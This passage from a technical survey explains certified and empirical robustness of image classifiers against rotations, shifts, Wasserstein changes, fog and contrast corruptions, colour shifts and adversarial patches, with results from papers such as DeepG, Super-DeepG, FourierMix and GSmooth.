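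Gradient search is usually the strongest attack inside norm balls, but for rotations and shifts it did worse than ten random guesses in every row. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error against the angle and the shift, they found many separate peaks, so gradient search tends to stop at a low one. Judged by gradient search, the adversarially trained MNIST network looks 81% robust, but its worst-case accuracy is at most 1.2%. Even the grid may miss bad angles between its points.

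Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet when the images were placed on a larger black canvas, which kept rotation from pushing their corners out of the frame. The networks therefore did not fail only because part of the picture was missing. The rotations are also unlikely to have changed the true labels, since a 6 has to turn by 180°, not 30°, before it reads as a 9.

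Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images nearly solved the problem on MNIST but hardly helped on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random movements did better, reaching 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet. Also taking a majority vote over randomly moved copies of the input raised these figures to 82% and 56%, though none of these defences comes with a proof of robustness.

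The networks in the two L-infinity rows were adversarially trained, not certified, and their robustness to small pixel changes gave little or no protection against movement. On MNIST, the L-infinity network kept 34% accuracy against shifts alone, while the ordinary network kept 90%. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity network did slightly better than the ordinary one under the full grid search and slightly worse against shifts or rotations alone. In a similar search by Rowe and colleagues, newer adversarially trained L-infinity networks kept 15.5% to 18.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary network.

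### Wasserstein distance

One experiment on a certified network points the other way. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, replaced the norm ball with a ball in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to travel to turn one image into another. First, scale both images so that their brightnesses add up to 1. A transport plan Π then states how much brightness Πᵢⱼ moves from pixel i to pixel j. If Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels, the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

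W(x, y) = min over Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ,

where the plan must use up exactly the brightness of x and produce exactly that of y. The shifted white line lies at distance 1 from the original, because all of its brightness moves by one pixel. In the two-pixel example, swapping (0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6) moves half the brightness by one pixel, so the distance is 0.5.

Wong and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to cause misclassification, staying within Wasserstein distance 0.1 of the originals, which is enough to move a tenth of an image's brightness by one pixel. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95% to 3%. A network certified at L-infinity radius 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%, although its certificate does not cover such changes. On MNIST, a network certified at radius 0.1 was also more robust than the ordinary one, but its accuracy eventually fell to zero as the allowed distance grew.

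This is evidence that certified training can help outside the certified ball, but we can infer little from it about shifts and rotations of a whole image. Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves it a distance of about 1, which is ten times the radius in the comparison, and the CIFAR-10 attack never went beyond 0.53. The two networks also had different architectures, and the certified one was much less accurate even before the attack.

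Hu, Salman and colleagues found that the attack was weak, often using less than half of the distance it was allowed. It took small steps that followed only the sign of the gradient, so they used larger steps that also followed its size. They tried both attacks on the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks. At a distance of about 0.1, by the newer paper's definition, accuracy was 82% under the old attack and 20% under the new one. They did not retest the L-infinity-certified network, so its 61% is only an upper limit, and a stronger attack might lower it considerably.

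They also found a flaw in the definition. Its first step scales every image to the same total brightness, so dimming an image adds no distance. In the two-pixel example, (0.3, 0.1) is at distance zero from (0.6, 0.2), even though only the second contains a bright pixel. Dividing all brightnesses by 30 made the Wasserstein-trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test set. The corrected definition requires the total brightness to stay the same.

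Even networks trained on the stronger attack gained little against ordinary movements. On MNIST images rotated by 20°, the network that Hu, Salman and colleagues trained this way scored 79%, while an ordinary one scored 92%. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 71% and the ordinary one 64%.

Interval bounds fail to certify a Wasserstein ball because they bound each pixel separately. If an image's brightness is spread evenly over 100 pixels, moving all of one pixel's brightness to a neighbour changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01. At radius 0.1, an attacker can therefore empty any given pixel, so every pixel's lower bound is zero. The resulting box contains a completely black image, even though the attacker can empty only a few pixels at once. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoid intervals by adding random noise to the flow of brightness between neighbouring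 pixels instead of to the pixel values. The vote over noisy copies then gives a certified radius in Wasserstein distance.

### Straight-line bounds on a rotated image

A certificate for rotation has to cover every angle in a range, including the infinitely many between any two sampled angles. To rotate an image, software turns each pixel position in the new image back by the angle to find the matching point in the original. That point usually falls between four original pixels, so the software mixes their brightnesses and gives the nearer ones more weight, which is called bilinear interpolation. As the angle grows, the point crosses from one group of four pixels into the next, and the resulting brightness follows a curve with sudden bends. The rotated versions of an image form a twisting path through a space with one dimension per pixel value.

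Bounding each pixel by its own interval encloses this path in a box that contains far more than the path. For example, if the bright spot in a two-pixel row (1, 0) shifts right by a distance d between 0 and 1, interpolation gives (1 − d, d). Suppose a classifier reports a spot whenever the total brightness exceeds 0.5. The total is always 1, so the classifier's answer never changes. But each pixel separately ranges from 0 to 1, so interval bounds only place the total between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. Bounds that keep the dependence on d succeed because (1 − d) + d = 1.

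DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), uses bounds of this second kind. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it works:

1. Split the range of angles into slices, and rotate the image by a number of sample angles within each slice.
2. For each pixel, find the straight line A·θ + B that lies below all the sampled brightnesses and as close to them as possible on average. Here θ is the angle. Find a second line above the samples in the same way.
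3. The true brightness might cross a line between two samples. Calculate how fast the gap between them can change with the angle, and move the line outwards far enough to rule this out.
4. Carry the linear bounds through the network. If the correct class wins in every slice, the certificate covers the whole range.

The third step applies a Lipschitz certificate to the rotation instead of the network. The result holds with certainty, but the calculation is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel.

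### Smoothing over the angle

Randomized smoothing can use random rotations instead of random pixel noise. The classifier rotates the image by many angles drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ degrees, and takes a vote over the predictions. Rotating the input by d degrees shifts the distribution of angles by d, so the argument for pixel noise still applies and gives a certified radius in degrees. With σ = 10° and 99% of the votes for the winning class, the radius would be about 23°.

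The argument assumes that rotating by one angle and then by another is the same as rotating once by their sum. This is false on a pixel grid. Shifting the row (0, 1, 0) by half a pixel spreads its brightness evenly over two pixels, and a second half-pixel shift spreads it over three, with values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A single shift by one pixel would have kept all the brightness in one pixel. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) bound the L2 size of this interpolation error. They then take the vote over a classifier already smoothed with pixel noise, so that an error of that size cannot change its answers.

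*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) treats rotation and scaling differently. It rotates the image by a series of closely spaced angles and certifies an ordinary L2 ball around each result. If the balls are large enough to contain the images at every angle in between, the whole range is certified. The method needs many balls because a single one around the original image would be too small to contain its rotated versions. If the balls are larger than the gaps require, the certificate also covers some pixel changes on top of the rotation.

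Both methods scale to larger networks than DeepG did, but their certificates, like all smoothing certificates, can be wrong with a small probability. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) say this risk may be unacceptable in uses such as driving.

### Training for the certificate

Yang and colleagues instead changed the network so that a crude but fast proof would succeed. Their verifier uses plain intervals and compensates for their imprecision with very thin slices. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, each slice is 0.0002° wide, which means 100,000 slices per image. A graphics processor can check them all in about half a second, so the verifier is fast enough to use during training. At each step, the method picks a random angle, calculates the worst scores the network could give in a thin slice around it, and adjusts the weights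 to improve them.

The table compares the share of images certified to the share DeepG certified for adversarially trained networks that were also trained on randomly transformed images. The DeepG figures come from 100 images each, and the others from the full test sets of 10,000. Shearing slants an image sideways.

| Test set | Certified changes, each up to the stated size | Adversarial training, DeepG | Certified geometric training |
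|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation 30° | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| MNIST | shifts of 2 pixels, horizontal and vertical | 77.0% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 34.0% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 10° | 65.0% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 39.0% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 43.0% | 42.3% |

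On CIFAR-10, adding more kinds of change required reducing the rotation from 10° to 1° or 2°, and the certified share of images still fell. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the best network classified 32.2% of unaltered images correctly and was certified on 17.4% for rotations of up to 5°.

The method also worked on a network that steers a car from camera images. For road scenes rotated by up to 2°, certified training narrowed the proven range of steering angles from about 180°, too wide to rule out any steering angle, to an average of 5.4°. The ordinary steering error was also slightly lower than with plain training.

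One of their comparisons comes close to testing norm-ball certification against rotation. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with interval bound propagation at L-infinity radius 2/255, using randomly rotated training images. The verifier certified 46.4% of test images for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 38.8% for a network trained adversarially on rotated images and 0.04% for one trained on rotated images alone. Norm-ball training therefore made rotation easier to certify, though less so than training on the rotation itself, which reached 63.2%. These figures count only the images for which the verifier found a proof, so the network at 0.04% may well withstand most rotations. Because every network was trained on rotated images, the comparison doesn't show how a network certified only in a norm ball would cope with them.

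### Super-DeepG

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA wanted to verify networks that detect runways during landing. In April 2026 they published Super-DeepG, which keeps DeepG's straight-line bounds and removes its slow steps. They proved that the best line must touch at least one of the sampled brightnesses. The program can therefore use a formula to calculate the best line through each sample and keep the best one overall, for all pixels at once. It also replaces DeepG's repeated refinement in the third step with a single pass over evenly spaced points. In one MNIST setting, the gap between a pixel's brightness and its line can change by at most 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree. Dividing a slice of 1° into 247 parts then limits the error between points to 0.001.

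On the first 100 MNIST test images, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98% for rotations of up to 30°, using slices of 1°. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds, which is 526 times faster. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, both certified 65%. DeepG took 40 minutes and Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds, or 1.9 seconds with fewer samples. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG ran on a GPU.

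The choice of slices matters as much as the choice of method. With slices of 6°, both programs certified only 86% of the same MNIST images. The network was the same, so the 12-point drop came from a looser proof. Thin slices alone are not enough. On the CIFAR-10 network, which had no certified geometric training, the interval verifier of Yang and colleagues never certified more than 23%, even with slices of two millionths of a degree.

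Super-DeepG was also applied to a Tiny ImageNet network that had no geometric training. The network classified 59% of the unaltered images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°, 36% for scaling by up to 2% and 48% for shearing by up to 2%. Super-DeepG covers classification so far, and extending it to locating a runway in an image remains future work.

Each of these proofs covers rotation as performed by a particular program, with its own rules for mixing pixels and filling the empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they filled the corners with black during training and with mirrored image content during testing, or vice versa. A tilted camera takes a new picture of the scene, which may not match any of the rotated images that the proof covers.

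### Combined movements

The attack of Engstrom and colleagues combined a rotation with two shifts, but the Super-DeepG experiments tested one kind of transformation at a time. The mathematics extends to combinations, but the amount of computation grows quickly. If a proof needs 100 slices for the angle and 100 for each shift, it needs a million for all three together. Certificates based on smoothing can also cover combinations, and Rowe and colleagues note that TSS does so.

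A certificate that covers only rotations also leaves out small pixel changes made after the rotation. Rowe and colleagues tested adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks against combined attacks, with rotations of up to 30°, shifts of up to three pixels and pixel changes of up to 0.031. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 82% accuracy against those alone, but fell to 0% when the attacker added pixel changes. One trained on pixel changes had 51% accuracy against those alone and 2.5% against the combination. Their best network, trained by alternating between the two kinds of attack and their combination, had 35% accuracy against the combination.

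They also proved a limit for linear classifiers in a simplified model where each input has one feature that usually reveals the class and many that each give a faint hint. A movement can change the strong feature's position, so a classifier has to spread its weight over every position that feature might move to. The other features in those positions give only faint hints, and small changes to their values can make them all indicate the wrong class. When an attack combines movement with these small changes, no linear classifier in this model does better than guessing, although one can be right more than 99% of the time on unaltered inputs. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

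## Fog, contrast and colour changes

Fog, low contrast and colour casts change nearly every pixel value without moving any objects. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 changes all 3,072 values and moves the image an L2 distance of about 5.5. With noise of σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 0.95, so a certificate for the original image does not cover the brighter one. Smoothing can also certify the prediction on the altered image, but for fog and low contrast the new radius is usually much smaller or zero.

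### Certified radii on corrupted images

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tests smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of CIFAR-10 test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. It compares three ways to train the base classifier. The simplest trains on images with added Gaussian noise, as Cohen and colleagues did. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training, and MACER adds a term to the training objective that rewards larger certified radii.

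They grouped the corruptions by spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness varies across an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. A low-frequency wave changes gradually from light to dark across the whole picture, while a high-frequency wave alternates between neighbouring pixels. The groups were:

- high frequency: three kinds of random noise, pixelation and JPEG compression;
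- middle frequency: four kinds of blur, and elastic distortion;
- low frequency: brightness, fog, frost, snow and reduced contrast.

At the highest severity, the average certified radius for the low-frequency group was up to about 54% lower than on unaltered images. The table gives the average certified radius for individual corruptions, averaged over all five severities.

| Corruption | Gaussian noise training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
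|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.483 | 0.509 |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.483 | 0.503 |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.477 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.443 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.381 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

With Gaussian noise training, reduced contrast cut the average certified radius by 70% and fog cut it by 59%, compared with 25% for frost, 15% for snow and 5% for brightness. The average loss was 6% for the high-frequency group and 23% for the middle group. Without fog and contrast, the low-frequency group would have had a larger average radius (0.393) than the middle group (0.353), so frequency alone does not explain these differences.

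The losses were even greater on ImageNet. A smoothed classifier's average certified radius fell from 0.600 on unaltered images to 0.027 under reduced contrast and 0.013 under fog.

The average certified radius counts each wrong answer as a radius of zero, so it would halve if half the correct answers became wrong, or if every radius shrank by half while the answers stayed correct. Sun and colleagues did not report accuracy for the certified networks, so their averages do not separate these effects. They found that uncertified robust networks stayed accurate on the same images, and concluded that the images were not too difficult to classify.

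That comparison shows the images were still legible, but not that large certified radii were possible. Halving an image's contrast moves every pixel value halfway towards the image's average, so two images with the same average are then half as far apart. If they belong to different classes, a classifier that labels both correctly must change its prediction within half the original distance. Some of the loss under fog and low contrast is therefore unavoidable, even for a classifier that labels every image correctly.

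### Adding one wave at a time

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not change the image's own contrast. They added a single wave pattern of L2 size 4 to each of 200 test images and calculated the average certified radius, repeating this for every frequency and direction. For all three training methods, the average radius was below 0.3 throughout the low and middle frequencies but stayed high near the highest frequencies. All the waves had the same L2 size, so the difference came from their frequency.

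With Gaussian noise training, the average radius was also larger for blue noise (0.351), which is strongest at high frequencies, than for brown noise (0.255), which is strongest at low frequencies.

The likely cause is the noise in the training images. In natural photographs, the strength of a pattern falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so a pattern ten times finer is about a hundred times weaker. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it hides fine detail but barely affects broad patterns of light and dark. A classifier trained on such images learns to ignore high-frequency changes and rely on the broad patterns, which are what fog alters. Sun and colleagues consider the theory behind this gap an open problem. They tested only randomized smoothing, and they conjecture that other certification methods have the same weakness.

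Newer smoothing methods may share the bias. Hedayatnia and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to their classifier's training images, although a diffusion model removes much of it before training.

### FourierMix

To counter the bias, Sun and colleagues proposed FourierMix, which creates extra training images that vary at every frequency:

1. Split an image into waves. Multiply the strength of each wave by a random factor, between 0.4 and 1.6 at the strongest setting, and shift its position slightly.
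2. Recombine the waves and blend the result with a randomly moved or stretched copy of the original.
3. Repeat this three times with fresh random choices, then blend the three results with the original.

The first step multiplies each wave instead of adding a fixed amount, so it changes strong and weak waves by similar proportions. The classifier then trains on noisy copies of these images, with a penalty whenever its predictions differ between copies or between versions of the same image. This penalty, called consistency training, also works without FourierMix. The table separates the effects of FourierMix and consistency training, and includes AugMix, an earlier method of blending distorted images. The "corrupted" columns average over all 15 corruptions.

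| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, fog | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.187 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.013 |
| with consistency training | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.013 |
| with AugMix and consistency training | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.252 | 0.727 | 0.390 | 0.040 |
| with FourierMix and consistency training | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.275 | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.039 |

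Consistency training alone raised the average radius on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.363 to 0.439, and adding FourierMix raised it to 0.460. On ImageNet, FourierMix added almost nothing to the overall average. It tripled the radius under fog, but only to 0.039, about a twentieth of the radius on unaltered images.

Sun and colleagues also tried adapting the classifier to 500 corrupted images before certifying it, which slightly reduced the average radius. Whether a training method helps can depend on which corruptions are used to test it. AutoAugment, which trains on many of the same distortions as CIFAR-10-C, raised the average radius on that dataset from 0.363 to 0.372 but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second collection with different corruptions.

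### Shifts in hue and saturation

An attacker can also choose a colour change to cause an error. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). Their attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, and keeps the value fixed. A green car may turn purple, but its outline and shading remain.

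Changing the colours of a whole image can be a large change in any Lp norm. Turning a pure red pixel pure green changes two of its three values by 1, so turning an all-red CIFAR-10 image green moves it an L2 distance of about 45.

The attack doesn't require access to the network's internals. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts and stops at the first pair that causes an error. It allows any hue shift from the start, but it limits the saturation shift to zero at first and raises the limit with each attempt, because large saturation shifts make an image grey or garish.

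The recolouring attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of images, the first random hue was enough to cause a misclassification. The adversarially trained Madry network fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on randomly recoloured images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 89.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, but they report no test in which people labelled the recoloured images.

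Later attacks recolour images more selectively. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes ColorFool, which finds and recolours the colour-sensitive regions of an image, and ReColorAdv, which learns one colour transformation and applies it to every pixel.

The Madry network has no certificate, so its failure is only indirect evidence about certified networks. Sun and colleagues tested a related change on a smoothed classifier by imitating the colour fringes that appear when a lens focuses red, green and blue light at slightly different positions. When the classifier was trained with Gaussian noise, its average certified radius fell from 0.461 to 0.269. They did not choose the fringes to fool the classifier, so a deliberate attack might do more damage.

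### Colour changes as an extra layer

A norm ball large enough to contain a colour shift would also contain many unrelated images. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues avoided this problem in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) with Semantify-NN, which adds a layer in front of the classifier that takes the size of the colour shift and produces the recoloured image. For a given photograph, the combined network then has one input number instead of thousands of pixel values, so an ordinary verifier can certify the prediction over a range of shift sizes.

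In the toy classifier, brightening both pixels of (0.6, 0.2) by b gives a score of 2·(0.6 + b) − 3·(0.2 + b) = 0.6 − b. The score stays positive, so the answer is A for every b up to 0.4, where the first pixel reaches full brightness. The L-infinity certificate only covered changes of up to 0.12 per pixel.

Hue also fits into such a layer. Mohapatra and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 is a full turn of the colour wheel. For a fully saturated colour, the red component is 1 until the hue reaches 1, falls in a straight line to 0 at hue 2, stays at 0 until 4, and rises to 1 again at 5. If σₖ(h) stands for the larger of h − k and 0, the red component is

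1 − σ₁(h) + σ₂(h) + σ₄(h) − σ₅(h).

Each σ term is a ReLU function, which verifiers already handle. Green and blue follow the same pattern at other points on the wheel.

Mohapatra and colleagues compared this method with the obvious alternative of calculating each pixel value's range under the colour shift and giving those ranges to an L-infinity verifier. On one convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the alternative certified a hue shift of 2.8° on average at best. The extra layer raised this to 24°, and also splitting the range into smaller parts and certifying each separately raised it to 108°. A grid search found errors at an average of 118°, so the proof came close to the true limit. For saturation and lightness, the certified ranges were 96% and 90% of the shifts at which the search found errors.

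These figures overstate the protection against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer, because each test considered only one randomly chosen wrong class. The networks were also small and classified 60% to 70% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. People still have to decide how wide a range of colours to certify, since a lightness of 0 turns every photograph black.

Smoothing over the size of the change works on larger networks. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, calculate numerically how quickly the vote can change as brightness or contrast changes. On 500 ImageNet images, they certified 69% for brightness changes of up to 0.4 in either direction and 68% for contrast between 0.6 and 1.4 times the original. With different training noise, they certified 62% for both changes together. When they added shifts of up to 15 pixels, the certified share fell to 6%,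 even with narrower ranges for brightness and contrast. They attribute such losses partly to excessive smoothing, which leaves the correct class with less than half the vote.

### Corruptions without a simple formula

Defocus blur and pixelation are harder to certify than brightness because applying either one twice does not generally give the same result as applying it once at a higher strength. Rotation on a pixel grid has the same problem. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to imitate the corruption and certifies the classifier against the imitation.

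Their network turns the strength of the corruption, θ, and the image, x, into two separate codes, adds the codes together, and decodes the sum into a corrupted image. Written as a formula, this is H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)). GSmooth then takes a vote over many random strengths, with additional random noise in the code. The second kind of noise covers the mismatch between two successive corruptions and a single stronger one. The certified strength is

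R = (1 / 2M) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where M is the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

Here σ₁ is the spread of the random strengths, σ₂ is the spread of the noise in the code, and D measures the mismatch. If D is zero, M equals 1/σ₁ and the formula is the usual one for randomized smoothing. A larger mismatch reduces the certified strength. Raising σ₂ offsets this, but the extra noise makes the images harder to classify.

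The imitation is never perfect, so Hao and colleagues prove a limit on how much their certificate shrinks for the real corruption. If the imitation always lies within an L2 distance ε of the real result, the true certified strength is greater than R·(1 − A·ε), where A depends on the imitating network but not on the classifier. The proof requires a bound on the error over the whole range of strengths, so a small average error on sample images is not enough.

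On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 82.5% of images for changes in brightness and contrast, 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. When Hao and colleagues attacked the classifier by searching for the worst defocus blur, its accuracy was 25.5%. It therefore misclassified almost every image without a certificate, so the low certified figure is not due to a loose proof. The paper's main certified results do not include fog, frost or snow.

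### Learned perturbation sets

Wong and Kolter, who built one of the certified MNIST networks that Song and colleagues attacked, proposed learning the perturbation set from examples. The method of Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of images in which the second is a corrupted version of the first. For CIFAR-10, they used 12 corruptions at the highest severity, which gave about 600,000 pairs.
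2. Train an encoder to summarise the corruption in a short code, and a decoder g to rebuild the corrupted image from the original x and the code z. This pair of networks is a conditional variational autoencoder. A penalty during training keeps the codes close to a bell curve.
3. Define the perturbation set as every image g(z, x) for which the length of z is at most ε.
4. Certify the classifier with randomized smoothing, but add the noise to the code instead of the pixels.

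The certified radius is now a length in the space of codes. A radius of 3.9, the median length for the test corruptions, covers most defocus blur and JPEG compression, but a radius of 5 still leaves out fog, frost and snow.

The best smoothed classifier was certified on 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 and on none at 10.2, the 75th percentile. In principle, its noise level allowed certificates up to 10.2. But the random codes it used had a typical length of about 23, near the learned set's outer radius of 28, so its votes came from severely corrupted images.

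Adversarial training on the learned set gave robustness to larger perturbations, but without a proof. Under attack at radius 10.2, the network trained this way classified 55.6% of images correctly, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary network, 20.6% for one trained against L2 attacks and 23.6% for one trained against L-infinity attacks. Training against norm-ball attacks thus gave some protection against these corruptions, but much less than training on the corruptions did.

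As with GCERT, the certificate's value depends on the learned set, which can be too small or too large. Wong and Kolter prove that successful training puts a close approximation of each corrupted training image into the set, but the real corrupted image may lie slightly outside it. Corruptions absent from the training pairs may be missing altogether. On three such corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation), the best certified classifier had 65.0% accuracy, compared with 84.7% on the corruptions it had trained on.

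Wong and Kolter's theorems do not prevent the set from containing unrealistic images, because a decoder that is accurate on average can still produce a very bad image for a few codes. They accept some extra images in the set because they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small.

The excess was visible in a set of lighting changes learned from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. A smoothed network that labelled the material at every pixel was certifiably correct on 12.4% of pixels at the median radius of 7.35. At the full radius of 17, attacks within the learned set began to cast dark shadows that hid objects, so a certificate at that radius would require the network to keep labelling materials that people can no longer see.

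## Patches and changes measured in another norm

A certificate in one Lp norm also covers some changes measured in another, because a ball in one norm contains smaller balls in the others. On large images, the radius that carries over can be tiny.

### Converting a certified radius

If an attacker changes each of an image's d values by at most ε, the L2 size of the change is at most √(d·ε²) = ε·√d, which it reaches when every value changes by the full ε. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore rules out every L-infinity attack with ε up to r/√d. No single value can change by more than the L2 size of the whole change, so an L-infinity certificate of radius r also holds within an L2 distance of r.

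An L2 certificate guarantees an L-infinity radius equal to the L2 radius divided by the square root of the number of colour values in the picture. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388, so an L2 radius of 127/255, or roughly 0.5, guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 0.33/255. The certificate therefore does not cover brightening the whole picture by one step of 1/255. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, the same L2 radius guarantees 2.3/255. In the other direction, an L-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03.

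Cullen and colleagues state the general rule as a theorem. If a certificate has radius r in the Lp norm, attacks measured in the Lq norm become possible beyond a size of

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

For p = 2 and q = ∞, 1/q is zero and the factor is 1/√d, which is 1/388 on ImageNet. For p = ∞ and q = 2, the power of d is greater than 1, so the factor is 1. Both results agree with the derivation above. Beyond the stated size, the certificate does not rule out an attack, but the classifier may still resist one. The toy classifier has an L2 radius of 0.166 at (0.6, 0.2), which converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.118. The direct calculation gave 0.12.

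### Certifying several norms at once

One way to cover two norms is to certify a ball in one that is large enough to contain the ball in the other. This works for small radii on small images. On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball of radius 0.44 contains the L-infinity ball of radius 2/255, and current smoothing methods certify more than 60% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5. On ImageNet, containing an L-infinity ball of the same radius requires an L2 radius of about 3.04. The smoothing method of Hedayatnia and colleagues certifies 45 percentage points fewer images at an L2 radius of 3.0 than at 0.5.

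Another way is to train one network for both balls. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) does this to try to raise union accuracy, the share of images certified in every chosen norm. Union accuracy depends on how much the sets of images certified in each norm overlap, as well as on the size of each set. If a network certifies 60% of images in L2 and 50% in L-infinity, its union accuracy is 50% when every image certified in L-infinity is also certified in L2, but 10% when the two sets overlap as little as possible. The paper also analyses a trade-off in which lower error in one norm can come with higher error in the other.

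Cullen and colleagues point out that earlier work on combining several certificates covered only the L2 norm, and that each additional certificate per image requires more computation. A network certified separately in an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball still has no guarantee against a change that combines the two, such as a small L-infinity change added to an image already at the edge of the L2 ball.

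### How far a patch moves an image

A sticker on a road sign completely changes a small region of the image and leaves the rest alone. In the usual threat model for such an adversarial patch, the attacker can place a square of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pixel values.

A 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 25 pixels, or 75 colour values. Each value can change by up to 1, so the patch can have an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of √75, about 8.7. Typical certified radii are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. An attacker who changed all 75 values equally could change each by only about 15 of 255 brightness steps and stay within the L2 radius. An L2 ball large enough to contain every such patch would also include changes of about 40 steps to every value in the image.

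In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that a 5 by 5 pixel patch reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks from 66.5% to 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.5% to 3.3% on MNIST. They also broke two defences that try to find and suppress the patch before classifying. One of these smooths out sharp changes in brightness. On ImageNet, with 42 by 42 pixel patches confined to the corners, it kept 78% accuracy against an ordinary attack but only 14% once the attack took the smoothing into account.

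Few researchers have tested patches on the kinds of classifier that come with Lp certificates. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested randomized smoothing on a network that recognises ten people. Their attack drew eyeglass frames onto each face and filled them with a pattern computed to cause an error. The frames covered 6.5% of the pixels, so the attack could change an image by an L2 distance of up to 99. At all three noise levels, accuracy fell below 20% under fairly weak attacks and often to nearly zero under stronger ones. The same networks did well against the L2 attacks they were designed for. With noise of σ = 1, accuracy was 93.0% on unaltered faces and 83.0% under L2 attacks of size 3.

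Smoothing did better against stickers on stop signs. The best version kept slightly over 60% accuracy, nearly 40 points below its accuracy on unaltered signs. The test used only 40 stop signs, in images of 32 by 32 pixels, and simulated the stickers digitally. Wu and colleagues did not report certified radii in either experiment, but smoothing at these noise levels cannot certify a radius close to the size of the eyeglass attack. Adversarial training on rectangles of computed noise raised accuracy on the stop signs to over 90%, but it provides no proof of robustness.

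### Interval bounds for every patch position

Chiang and colleagues also published the first certificate for patches. If the patch's position is known, interval bound propagation needs only different input bounds, which let every value inside the patch range from 0 to 1 and keep every value outside it fixed. The method repeats the calculation for every possible position and keeps the worst margin. A 5 by 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image.

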